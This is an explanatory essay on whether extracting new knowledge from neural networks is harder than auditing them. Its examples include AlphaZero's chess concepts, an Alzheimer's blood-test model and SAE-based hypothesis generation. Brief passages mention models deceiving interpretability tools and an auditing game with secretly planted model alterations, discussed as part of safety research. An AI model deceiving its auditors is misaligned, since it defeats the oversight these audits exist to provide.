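# Whether extracting knowledge from AI models is harder than auditing them for safety

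## What are the two uses, and in what senses could one be harder?

Developers choose a neural network's design and training method, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit the data. The developers usually don't know what procedure the trained network follows to get from input to output. Interpretability is the study of that procedure through the network's internals.

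Researchers read a network's internals for two different reasons. One is knowledge extraction. A network that predicts something better than any human expert has presumably picked up on something the experts missed, and reading its internals might reveal what that is. The other is auditing. A network might be dangerous or defective in ways that ordinary testing doesn't bring out, and reading its internals might reveal the problem before anyone relies on it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list both among the field's goals in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors. It isn't obvious which is harder, partly because the same tools serve both.

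### What researchers read inside a network

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a topic, a property or a plan. (The terminology isn't settled. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, keep "feature" for the number itself and call the thing it stands for a "concept".)

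A single neuron, which is one entry in the list, tends to respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to find features by looking at neurons one at a time. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network can hold more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, so long as only a few features are active at once. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this is still a hypothesis and may prove useful without being fundamentally right.

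A researcher who already knows which concept she wants to detect can train a probe. She labels inputs by whether the concept applies, records the network's activations on each one, and fits a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. Probes are simple and often work well, but they have two limits that are important for auditing. A probe can only detect a concept that someone thought to label, and its success shows that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it.

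A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that rewrites each list of activations as a short selection from a long menu of candidate features. In one common version, given activations x, it computes

z = ReLU(TopK(E(x − a) + b)), and then x̂ = Fz + c,

where training sets the matrices E and F and the offsets a, b and c. TopK keeps only the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entry to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible, by minimising the squared distance ‖x̂ − x‖². The list z can be much longer than x, but at most K of its entries are active at a time, and in practice many of those entries turn out to have a recognisable meaning. Early examples include "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". There are far too many entries for people to name by hand, so researchers show a language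 model some texts that activate an entry strongly and some that don't, and ask it what the first group has in common.

The list of features that an autoencoder finds is incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder that had 16 million candidate features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder had therefore missed a fair amount of what the network was doing, which is a nuisance if you want one interesting feature but a much more serious problem if you want all of them.

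Peng and colleagues point out that a concept is an input to a probe, since the researcher supplies it, but an output of an SAE. They argue that this explains why SAEs lost to simpler methods in large tests on known concepts but still did well at finding concepts that nobody had listed.

Another method, steering, involves adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, and observing how the model's behavior changes. Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, and turning it up made the chatbot mention the bridge in every answer. Steering helps with the weakness of probes because if removing a direction leaves the output unchanged, the network probably wasn't relying on it. Here, "readout" means any result of an interpretability method, whether a probe's score, a labelled feature or a longer account of how features combine.

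### Olah's auditors and Olah's microscopes

Both uses appear in an essay by Evan Hubinger (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. At the time, Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI called Clarity. Hubinger warns that the essay gives his own interpretation of Olah's views, though Olah replied that he found it fairly accurate. The essay lists four ways interpretability could make advanced AI safer, in Olah's order of importance.

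The first use is auditing, in which developers examine a system with every interpretability tool they have before releasing it. If they find that it learned the wrong thing, they throw it away and train another. Olah calls this benefit a "mulligan", golfers' slang for a free second shot. Hubinger adds the condition that the system must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. He also says that developers would ideally audit throughout, as they build more and more capable systems, rather than only just before release.

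What Olah's team wanted from an audit was reliability. Interpretability tools shouldn't have to "get lucky" to stumble on a problem; they should catch it every time. To measure progress the team used an exercise called the auditing game. One researcher takes a network and secretly alters it, for instance so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out what the alteration was. She may use interpretability tools, but she may not look at examples of the network's mistakes. The appeal of the game is that somebody knows the right answer, so one can score the auditor. (Teams have since played it with language models, as a later section describes.)

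The two benefits in the middle of the list are that engineers who understand their networks could design them deliberately instead of by trial and error, and could train a network on how it reaches an answer as well as on the answer.

The last idea is what the essay calls a microscope AI, a model trained purely to predict some body of data and not allowed to act. People would use interpretability to find out what it learned, then act on that knowledge themselves. Olah suggested this as an alternative to agents, systems that take actions in the world. He observed that people worried about AI safety had mostly accepted that someone would build agents despite the dangers. The essay uses Google Translate as an example. Most people use it for its output, but a microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge it has implicitly absorbed in order to translate.

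Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive with agents, and he was mostly counting on the other three benefits. He had some hope that the machine learning community might change direction, or that a group of developers might have a long enough lead over its rivals to stay with microscopes for a while.

It would be easy to read a verdict on difficulty into all this, and I think wrong.

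The ranking is based on how much each use would help with safety. The doubt about microscopes is whether people who only look at models can keep up with people who let models act. Those who only look could fall behind even if a microscope is easy to build.

Olah thought that, with enough effort, researchers could translate a whole network into code that people can read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the original. Anyone with that translation could search the same text for discoveries and for defects, which makes it easy to overlook the question of which use is harder. While understanding is partial, as it is now, the two uses can differ in difficulty because they may require understanding different parts of the network. Olah also guessed that very simple models are easy to read, middling ones are muddled, and stronger ones have crisper concepts, until somewhere around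 human level the concepts stay crisp but become alien. If that is right, both uses would become harder, since the knowledge most worth extracting and the models most in need of an audit would both lie towards the alien end.

### Four tasks for one network

Suppose a network reads the measurements from a blood sample and predicts whether the patient will develop some disease. (A real network of roughly this kind comes up later.) Its training data come from several hospitals, one of which treats the sickest patients and sends its samples by a slow courier. Potassium leaks out of blood cells while a sample waits, so samples from that hospital show raised potassium. The network can therefore score well by recognising the hospital, but it will fail at any hospital with a faster courier. This worry is realistic, since Peng and colleagues cite several healthcare models that turned out to rely on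 spurious features.

There are at least four things one might want from looking inside this network.

| Task | Question about the network | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge extraction | What signal did it find? | Some true, new and intelligible finding exists |
| Targeted audit | Does it use the hospital's identity? | This sign is present, or it is absent |
| Open-ended audit | Does it use any improper shortcut? | Some problem exists, of a kind nobody specified |
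| Assurance | Can anyone justify saying that it never does? | No problem of the stated kind exists on any relevant input |

The division is this report's own, but it borrows from distinctions that Olah and Hubinger drew. *Interpretability* (Olah, 2021), a call for research proposals, separated known safety problems from unknown ones and asked for work that would let auditors catch problems they hadn't anticipated. The same distinction separates targeted audits from open-ended ones.

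Extraction needs only one finding to succeed. Suppose the network responds to a particular ratio of two proteins that rises years before diagnosis. If that is true of patients, new to medicine, and understandable to a doctor, the extraction has worked, even if the rest of the network remains unexplained. But the finding has to be true of the disease, not just of the network. If the network relies on potassium as a shortcut, a researcher could identify that correctly and still be wrong to announce potassium as an early marker. So extraction involves some auditing, because an unnoticed shortcut can look exactly like a discovery.

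In the targeted audit, the auditor starts with a specific suspicion, that the network relies on the hospital's identity. She labels samples by hospital and trains a probe on the activations. If the probe works, she removes the direction it found and checks whether the predictions change. The table slightly simplifies the logic. One sample on which the network relies on the hospital's identity is enough to establish "present", while "absent", taken strictly, is a claim about every sample the network could ever receive. In practice, the auditor would accept an error rate on a test set.

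In both extraction and an open-ended audit, the searcher is looking for something she can't name beforehand, and a list of SAE features that predict the disease would be a sensible start for either. They differ in what counts as success. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it as the answer, though it may be familiar once she sees it. Finding such a concept is enough for an auditor. Anyone who runs a laboratory already knows about courier delays, but finding that the network depends on them would still be a success. Extraction, in the strict sense, requires a finding that is new to people. An audit, however, also requires someone to judge which signals are improper, because the features aren't labeled that way.

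Assurance means establishing the negation of what an open-ended audit tries to show. Let P(p, x) mean that the network has problem p on input x, where p ranges over problems of the stated kind and x over relevant inputs. The open-ended audit tries to establish ∃p ∃x P(p, x), meaning that some problem occurs on some input. Assurance has to establish ∀p ∀x ¬P(p, x), meaning that no such problem occurs on any relevant input. A single problem on a single input refutes this second claim. A search that finds no problem doesn't prove it, unless there is further reason to believe the search would have found one. People easily confuse finding no problem with showing that none exists, because the two sound similar.

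Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, draws a related contrast between best-case transparency, which means picking a piece of a model and understanding it, and worst-case transparency, which means answering a question about the entire model, such as whether some property exists anywhere in it. He holds that safety mostly needs worst-case transparency, to show that "no part of the model is dangerous", and that open-ended exploration delivers only the best case. His distinction is useful but coarse here, because a question about the whole model can take little work to answer "yes", if the auditor happens to look in the right place, and a great deal to answer "no".

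### Four senses of "harder"

People who disagree about which use is harder may be making different comparisons. At least four are possible, and they can lead to different answers.

One sense of "harder" is having to claim more. Sharkey and colleagues observe that some goals require understanding only a particular feature or circuit (a group of components that together perform a task), while others might require a list of everything in the model. Monitoring for one kind of behaviour may also need to cover only a narrow range of inputs, while a formal proof may need to cover all of them. This gives a partial ranking of the audits, since a claim that no improper shortcut exists implies that the hospital shortcut doesn't. Extraction can't be ranked with the audits in this way, because its claim is about blood and disease, theirs are about the network, and neither kind of claim implies the other.

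One use could also be harder in the sense of needing more labelled data, computing power or expert time. A probe for hospital identity needs labels that the hospitals already have. Training an autoencoder for every layer of a large model takes a lot of computing power, and someone must then examine the features. Extraction also requires someone to recognise when a new pattern is significant, which takes skill in machine learning, interpretability and the science concerned. Sharkey and colleagues say that few fields have people with all of these skills.

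Claims also differ in how people can check them. Once a researcher has stated the protein ratio in words, others can measure it in new patients without using the network. Peng and colleagues argue that, for SAE findings in general, an unreliable feature does limited damage if researchers can test the hypothesis it suggested without relying on the feature. Checking a claim that the network uses the hospital's identity requires an experiment on the network, and no single experiment can show that the network never uses any shortcut. Checking is harder still if the model might act to mislead its examiners, which a blood-test predictor presumably would not.

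Finally, the two uses can be compared by what people have achieved so far. This is the most concrete comparison and probably the easiest to misread, because researchers choose what to work on. Sharkey and colleagues criticise "streetlight interpretability", the habit of studying tasks because they are simple to define and analyse, which makes the work look easier than it would be on a task chosen at random. This caution applies to both uses. A celebrated discovery may come from a network that happened to be easy to interpret, and a successful audit may have had a planted problem of a kind that was easy to find.

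## What must a readout deliver before people can learn something new from it?

The best argument that extraction is harder than auditing starts from the greater demands it places on a readout. An auditor with a definite suspicion can often make do with the score from a single probe. Someone who hopes to learn from the model needs a readout that covers enough of the network to include the part nobody knew about (breadth), that describes what the network really computes (faithfulness), and that a person can understand (comprehensibility). Even a faithful readout may still be wrong about the world, if the network relies on a pattern that its training data contained by accident.

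Chess illustrates these demands well because of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays the game better than any person. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to look ahead through possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network's outputs towards the moves the search chose and the results of the games, all of which AlphaZero plays against itself. Because training uses no human games, any idea in the network's activations that chess players would recognise can't have been copied from them. The activations may also contain ideas that no chess player has had.

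### Looking for something that isn't on a list

Sharkey and colleagues write that a researcher can start with a concept, as with a probe, or start with the network's parts and try to work out what each one does, as with an autoencoder. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried both in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

To start from concepts, they needed a long list of them in a form that a computer could calculate. They took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position with hand-written scores for things like mobility and king safety, and they wrote another 116 themselves, covering forks, pins, pawn structure and so on. They then drew 100,000 games from an archive of human chess and computed, for positions in those games, the value c of each concept and the network's activations z. The network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each.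 For every concept and layer, and for many copies of the network saved during training, they fitted a linear probe

g(z) = w·z + b

with a penalty that pushes most of the weights in w to zero. The penalty keeps the probe simple, so that it can't do much chess of its own. For concepts that take a range of values, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value and the sums run over positions that the fitting hadn't used. A score of 1 means the probe predicts the concept perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. As controls, the researchers also fitted probes to the raw board, to see what the network's processing added, and fitted probes to random numbers, to make sure that a probe couldn't succeed at just anything.

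Probes found many human chess concepts in the network. After 64,000 of its million training steps, they predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 by the tenth layer. Many concepts started to become readable at around step 32,000, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network looks ahead at least a little on its own, without the search. Some concepts never became readable, particularly ones about pawns, though the researchers suspect that the penalty on weights is part of the reason.

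They also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning from differences in piece counts alone. Over training, the weights for the pieces approached the values that beginners learn. In a similar exercise with broader concepts, material mattered first, and king safety and mobility began to matter later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, gave a similar account without looking inside the network. Before he saw the other results, he went through samples of 100 games between copies saved at different stages of training. He found that the earliest copy misjudged material and that later ones differed mostly in how well they handled attacks on the king. It's reassuring that the two methods agree, but it also means that anyone with Kramnik's understanding of chess could have learned this by watching the games.

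So far this is all knowledge people already had. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that working from a list of concepts risks missing any that aren't on it, and biases one's picture of the network towards those that are. They partly got around this by looking at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. A sensible explanation is that Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula can ignore an imminent capture, whereas AlphaZero's search doesn't extend itself in this way, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe's errors had pointed to something Stockfish's score leaves out, though the researchers expect most errors to be less informative.

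To work in the opposite direction, starting from the parts, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations as sums of a small number of recurring patterns and needs no labels. This gave them 36 patterns for each of 20 layers, or 720 in all. Some were readable, including one in the third layer that counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square. But most patterns in later layers remained unexplained. Perhaps 36 was the wrong number, or the activations no longer lined up with the squares of the board, or the patterns represented something too complicated to recognise without first understanding the earlier layers.

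Two rough measures of breadth are the share of parts that anybody can explain and the reconstruction test that showed how much the GPT-4 autoencoder had missed. Neither is quite adequate. A reconstruction could preserve nearly all of a network's performance and still leave out the one unfamiliar thing the network had learned, especially if that thing only matters in rare cases. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of a study described below, compares the search to finding a needle in a haystack because the space of possible internal representations is so vast.

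### Whether the network uses what the readout describes

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes, like any others, measure correlation and can't show that the network uses a concept. The activations might encode another quantity that correlates with the human concept, and testing the probe on new positions won't reveal this if the two are also correlated there.

The usual remedy is to intervene, which is awkward in chess. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network uses the fact that a queen is open to capture. She could edit the position to make the queen safe. But if the queen is pinned, shielding its king from attack, moving it puts the king in check and changes many other concepts too. She could instead edit the activations that seem to encode the capture. This tests her question more directly, but it may put the activations in a state that no real position would produce.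 A change in the output may then show only that she disrupted the network.

Researchers measure faithfulness by how closely an intervention's effects match the prediction, so a flawed intervention makes the measurement less reliable. This matters a bit less for extraction than it might seem because, as Peng and colleagues point out, people can test an idea without relying on the feature that suggested it.

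The opposite case, where the readout is faithful and the idea is wrong, as with the potassium shortcut, is more misleading. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A perfect readout of such a model would show a link between fingers and fish. Better interpretability tools would not help, because the readout would already be accurate, so someone would have to check the link against real fish.

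### Concepts that people might not be able to follow

Sharkey and colleagues count someone as understanding a network if she can use what she knows of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This suggests measuring a readout's comprehensibility by giving it to people and testing whether they can predict what the network does on inputs they haven't seen, or whether they get better at the network's task themselves. Asking whether the explanation sounds sensible is easier but a poor substitute, because people readily accept a plausible label that wouldn't help them predict anything.

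A network's method can be hard to follow even when the task is trivial. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and they were fortunate that mathematicians had known about the method for two centuries. A stronger model might use a method that isn't in any textbook.

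Olah expects strangeness of this kind to grow once models pass human level. The reasoning behind his curve is roughly that a network improves up to that point by learning cleaner versions of distinctions people also draw, and after that has to improve by learning distinctions people don't draw. When a reader asked where on the curve he would put AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, Olah offered what he called wild speculation. He guessed that it must have abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could still understand such "alien" concepts with effort. He pictured concepts gradually becoming harder to absorb while remaining extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them. A network doesn't have to be superhuman overall to teach people something. Olah said that ordinary image classifiers had taught him more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds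 apart.

If he is right, the concepts most worth extracting would tend to be the hardest for people to learn. This affects an auditor less, because the problem she is looking for may be mundane, like a slow courier, even in a model whose better ideas she can't understand.

AlphaZero provides only weak evidence about the curve. McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in it, although it plays better than any human and did not learn from humans. This is some reason to doubt that concepts turn alien quickly. But probes for human concepts cannot detect any other kind. Alien concepts could produce the unexplained patterns in the later layers, but so could a factorisation that was too crude. AlphaZero's superhuman play also comes from combining the network with search. The network alone is weaker, so it may not be as far along the curve as the program's results suggest.

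### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could go beyond finding human knowledge in the network and learn something new from it. Five of them then worked on a study that tried to do this, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). It looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't, and tested whether some of the world's best players could learn them.

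A concept here is a direction v in the network's activations. If a researcher already has examples of a concept, she can look for a v such that v·z⁺ is greater than v·z⁻, where z⁺ is the activations for any position that shows the concept and z⁻ is those for any position that doesn't. Many directions may satisfy this, so the method favours one with few large entries. Finding it is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. But nobody has examples of an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues took the contrast from AlphaZero's own search. In a given position, the search explores the line of play it chooses and others it rates as clearly worse. A direction that separates the positions along the chosen line from those along the rejected ones should capture something about why the plan is good, whether or not people have a word for it.

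They used steering to test whether the network uses these directions, amplifying them and observing the effect on AlphaZero's choice of moves. McGrath and colleagues had discussed this kind of intervention but had not carried it out.

The researchers then applied two filters. The filter for teachability used a weaker network as a stand-in for a human student. For each candidate concept, they chose positions that showed it strongly, trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and tested it on other positions with the same concept. They kept the concept only if this training made the student agree with AlphaZero more than training on unrelated positions did. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

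The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers derived a set of basic directions from the activations that each collection of games produced, and tested which set better reconstructed each candidate concept. If the directions from human games did at least as well, the concept was presumably not new. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Together, the filters passed about 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates.

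The test on people was important because both filters are proxies. A concept that a neural network can learn from examples may still be beyond a person, and one missing from the archive of human games may be something that strong players understand but seldom get to use.

Four grandmasters each solved a set of puzzles, which were positions that showed the selected concepts. They then studied puzzles with AlphaZero's moves shown, and finally solved a new set based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the final set than on the first.

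This result is encouraging, but the study's design makes it weak evidence. Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles per phase, so one puzzle changes a score by 6 to 8 percentage points, and a small gain could come from a slightly easier set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the study describes no control group, such as players who practised on AlphaZero's moves in positions without the concept. So the players may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general, perhaps by giving more thought to moves they would normally dismiss. The paper also describes a case in which the learning failed. Since a player could in principle learn to copy a mistake, Schut and colleagues checked that AlphaZero's judgement of the positions was right. This is fairly easy in chess, where further analysis can show whether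 a plan works, but most sciences have no equivalent check.

The grandmasters saw examples of the concept but were never given a definition. They picked up something that let them choose different moves, which meets the standard of understanding a readout well enough to act with it. That may be all a chess player wants. A medical researcher who had only developed a feel for which blood samples the network would flag would have a harder time, because other laboratories couldn't test that intuition.

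### How many findings would survive?

Suppose an autoencoder finds 10,000 features in a scientific model. The table uses invented numbers to show how quickly these demands can shrink that set. Each share applies to the features left from the row above.

| Requirement | Share that meets it (invented) | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the autoencoder | | 10,000 |
| Faithful | 60% | 6,000 |
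| Comprehensible | 30% | 1,800 |
| True of the world | 20% | 360 |
| New to people | 1% | 3.6 |

That leaves between three and four findings. To find them, a specialist has to look at all 1,800 comprehensible features, most of which are false or already known. At ten minutes each, that takes 300 hours, or more than 80 hours per finding, before anyone runs an experiment.

Better interpretability tools would help less than one might hope. If every feature were faithful and comprehensible, and the shares for truth and novelty stayed the same, there would be 20 findings instead of 3.6. The novelty share is by far the smallest, and it depends on how much the model contains that people don't already know, which no readout can change. But the shares for truth and novelty might not stay the same. If Olah is right about alien concepts, new findings should be more common among the features people can't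 follow. In the example, 4,200 features are faithful but not comprehensible. If 20% of those were true and 10% of the true ones were new, the model would contain another 84 discoveries that people couldn't understand.

The actual rates in the chess study were quite different, with the teachability test eliminating nearly all the concepts and the novelty test very few. One possible reason is that AlphaZero never learned from human games, whereas a model trained on the scientific literature would mostly contain what has already been published. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the concepts were taught to another network rather than to people, but they are a reason not to assume that novelty is always the main obstacle.

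None of this shows that extraction is the harder task, because one finding is enough, however much of the model stays unread. In the example, each feature has a 0.036% chance of being a finding, so someone who reads half of the features can expect half of the findings. If the chances are independent, reading n features gives a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.00036)ⁿ of at least one finding, which is about 51% for 2,000 features, a fifth of the list. Breadth therefore matters much less to a researcher looking for new knowledge than to someone who wants to claim that a model is safe, since one missed feature can invalidate that claim.

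The chess study fits this reply. Schut and colleagues discarded almost all their candidates and left most of AlphaZero unexplained, but they still had something to show the grandmasters. The biology and social science findings described in the next section also came from models that nobody has fully interpreted.

The reply assumes that a finding sits in a single feature and that any finding will do. If a discovery depends on how four features work together, and a researcher can read half of the model's features, she can read all four only about one time in sixteen. Unread features are also a problem for someone with one particular question, such as how a network predicts the structure of a protein. Other findings from the model won't answer her question, and missing one feature may prevent her from answering it at all.

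## What has been learned by looking inside models?

Outside games, the most prominent claim to have learned something new from a model's internals concerns a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The model resembles the invented network with the slow courier and raises some of the same worries.

### The Pleiades study

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Some of this DNA carries methyl groups, small chemical tags whose pattern differs between types of cell, so a blood sample gives some indication of which types have been dying. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on data of this kind. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The training data contained 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for one letter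 of DNA or for the presence of a methyl group. Pleiades was trained partly to predict the next token, as language models are.

Prima Mente added a second network on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's. This network combines Pleiades's activations for individual fragments into a summary of each region of the genome, combines those into a summary of the person, and uses that to predict whether the person has the disease. Prima Mente trained it on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

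Prima Mente then wanted to know what the model had learned. Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) to choose from and limited laboratory time, according to *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a customer story from Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked with it.

Staff of both companies described the work in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026). Using probes trained on the last layer of Pleiades, they could read a fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its place in the genome less well. The probes didn't show which properties the disease prediction uses, so they trained an SAE on the same layer and applied gradient attribution, which estimates how much a small change in each feature would change the prediction. Nine features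 accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, based on earlier work on Alzheimer's.

They also looked at how the layer arranges DNA fragments of different lengths. Projected to three dimensions, the activations trace a smooth U-shaped curve that bends differently at certain lengths. Two of these lengths, 147 and 167 base pairs (letters of DNA), were already familiar to biologists. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, with 147 base pairs around each spool and about 20 more linking it to the next. Goodfire's account is inconsistent about 167, which is described as a low point of the curvature in one place and a peak in another. The researchers still used lengths from the curve as cut-offs in their next step.

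The researchers then set Pleiades aside and tested whether fragment length alone could predict the disease. They computed seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of fragments too short to wrap a whole spool, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measures for 81 people. With so many candidates, some will fit by luck, so they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept only the 11 measures that were selected at least 90 times. They then used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to predict the disease from those 11 measures.

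The test used 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen person without the disease. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to two previously reported kinds of marker.

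| What the simple classifier uses | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The final classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients, which is some evidence that it detects Alzheimer's specifically rather than brain disease in general.

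### How solid the Alzheimer's finding is

The intervals are wide because they are based on only 25 people. If 12 of them were patients, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.08. The interval for fragment length overlaps considerably with the other two, so the study doesn't establish that length generalises better than methylation, though it's plausible. Other small studies favour methylation. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* (Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova, 2025), a review, describes work in which methylation patterns in blood DNA identified every Alzheimer's patient. That result is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.55, and larger cohorts will be needed to resolve the disagreement.

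It is also unclear whether the simple classifier's 11 measures recover most of what Pleiades uses or only a small part of it. Goodfire describes the full model as comparable to leading protein biomarkers, but the text of its report gives no AUROC for the full model on the 25 people. The trade publication GEN reports an 89% success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when combined with protein markers, but it gives no cohort sizes, and a success rate isn't comparable with an AUROC. The classifier's success shows that fragment length is informative about these patients, but the evidence that Pleiades relies on fragment length comes from the attribution results.

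Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review of research on DNA fragments, that the mix of fragment lengths in a blood sample depends on the collection tube and on how long the blood waits before processing. In one type of tube, a delay lets white blood cells add their own DNA. If the patients' samples usually waited longer than those from healthy people, fragment length would predict Alzheimer's for much the same reason that potassium predicted the invented disease.

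The researchers ranked each measure across regions within each person, which should cancel any distortion that affects all regions alike. They also tested on a second cohort, which guards against a quirk of the first but wouldn't help if patients' blood was handled differently from everyone else's in both. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can't tell real pathology from an artifact of data collection. Fragments with less methylation also tend to be shorter, as Liu and colleagues note, so length may partly stand in for the methylation that the researchers had expected to find.

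Fragment length was not a new idea either. Liu and colleagues trace its use in detecting cancer to a 2012 patent, and *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared 48 stroke patients with 20 healthy people. For Alzheimer's, a review by Stancheva and colleagues, published five months before Goodfire's report, cites a study that had already found notable differences in fragmentation between patients and healthy people. Goodfire mentions the cancer research and says that nobody had applied the approach to Alzheimer's systematically. That may well be right, since *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which measured fragments in 1,446 people, also describes detection of ageing-related diseases as unexplored. The finding seems more like a neglected lead than a "novel class of biomarkers".

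Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a web page for prospective customers, calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that people then adapt to particular tasks). This is the company's judgement of its own work. The companies say that validation of the finding is still under way, and the published evidence for it appears to come entirely from them.

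Even if the finding holds up, the researchers could have reached it without looking inside Pleiades. Anyone with Prima Mente's data could have put fragment length, methylation and cell type through the same selection procedure and obtained the same table. Fragment length was a familiar candidate, since cancer researchers had used it for years. Looking inside the model gave the researchers a reason to try it first, which Goodfire similarly describes as "hypothesis triage". Such triage is useful when each laboratory test is expensive, and here it took only nine features from one layer of a large model.

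### Hypotheses from text

Social scientists often have a large collection of texts with an outcome for each, such as headlines and how many readers clicked on them, and want to know what in the text predicts the outcome. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use an SAE to suggest answers.

An embedding model first turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its content, and the SAE rewrites that list as a few active features. The SAE doesn't see the outcomes. A regression then picks out the features that predict them, by choosing weights β that minimise

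(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁,

where N is the number of texts, y holds their outcomes, and Z has a row for each text and a column for each feature. The last term is a penalty like the one on the chess probes, and it leaves a short list of features. A language model then labels each feature on the list with a phrase, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". That phrase is the hypothesis. To test it, researchers can put the SAE aside, have a language model mark which of a fresh set of texts fit the phrase, and check whether those texts have different outcomes from the rest.

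The phrase won't match the feature perfectly, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Let S(Z) be the difference in average outcome between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference between texts that fit the phrase and texts that don't. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]).

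Precision here is how often the feature is active when the phrase fits, and recall is how often the phrase fits when the feature is active. The two probabilities are the share of texts that don't fit the phrase and the share that don't activate the feature.

Suppose, for example, that a feature is active on 5% of headlines, and that their average outcome is 0.6, against 0.4 for the rest, so S(Z) is 0.2. If the phrase describing the feature also fits 5% of headlines, with precision and recall of 0.9, δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. The average outcome of headlines that fit the phrase must then differ from that of the rest by at least 0.095. If precision and recall are only 0.7, δ is about 0.32, which exceeds S(Z), so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the phrase might still predict well. A label therefore has to be quite accurate for the theorem to be useful, at least for effects of this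 size.

The researchers tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew which hypotheses it should find. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its proposals that were right with the share of right answers it proposed, was at least 0.06 higher than those of the other methods. On three real datasets, 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three baselines. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on a language model throughout.

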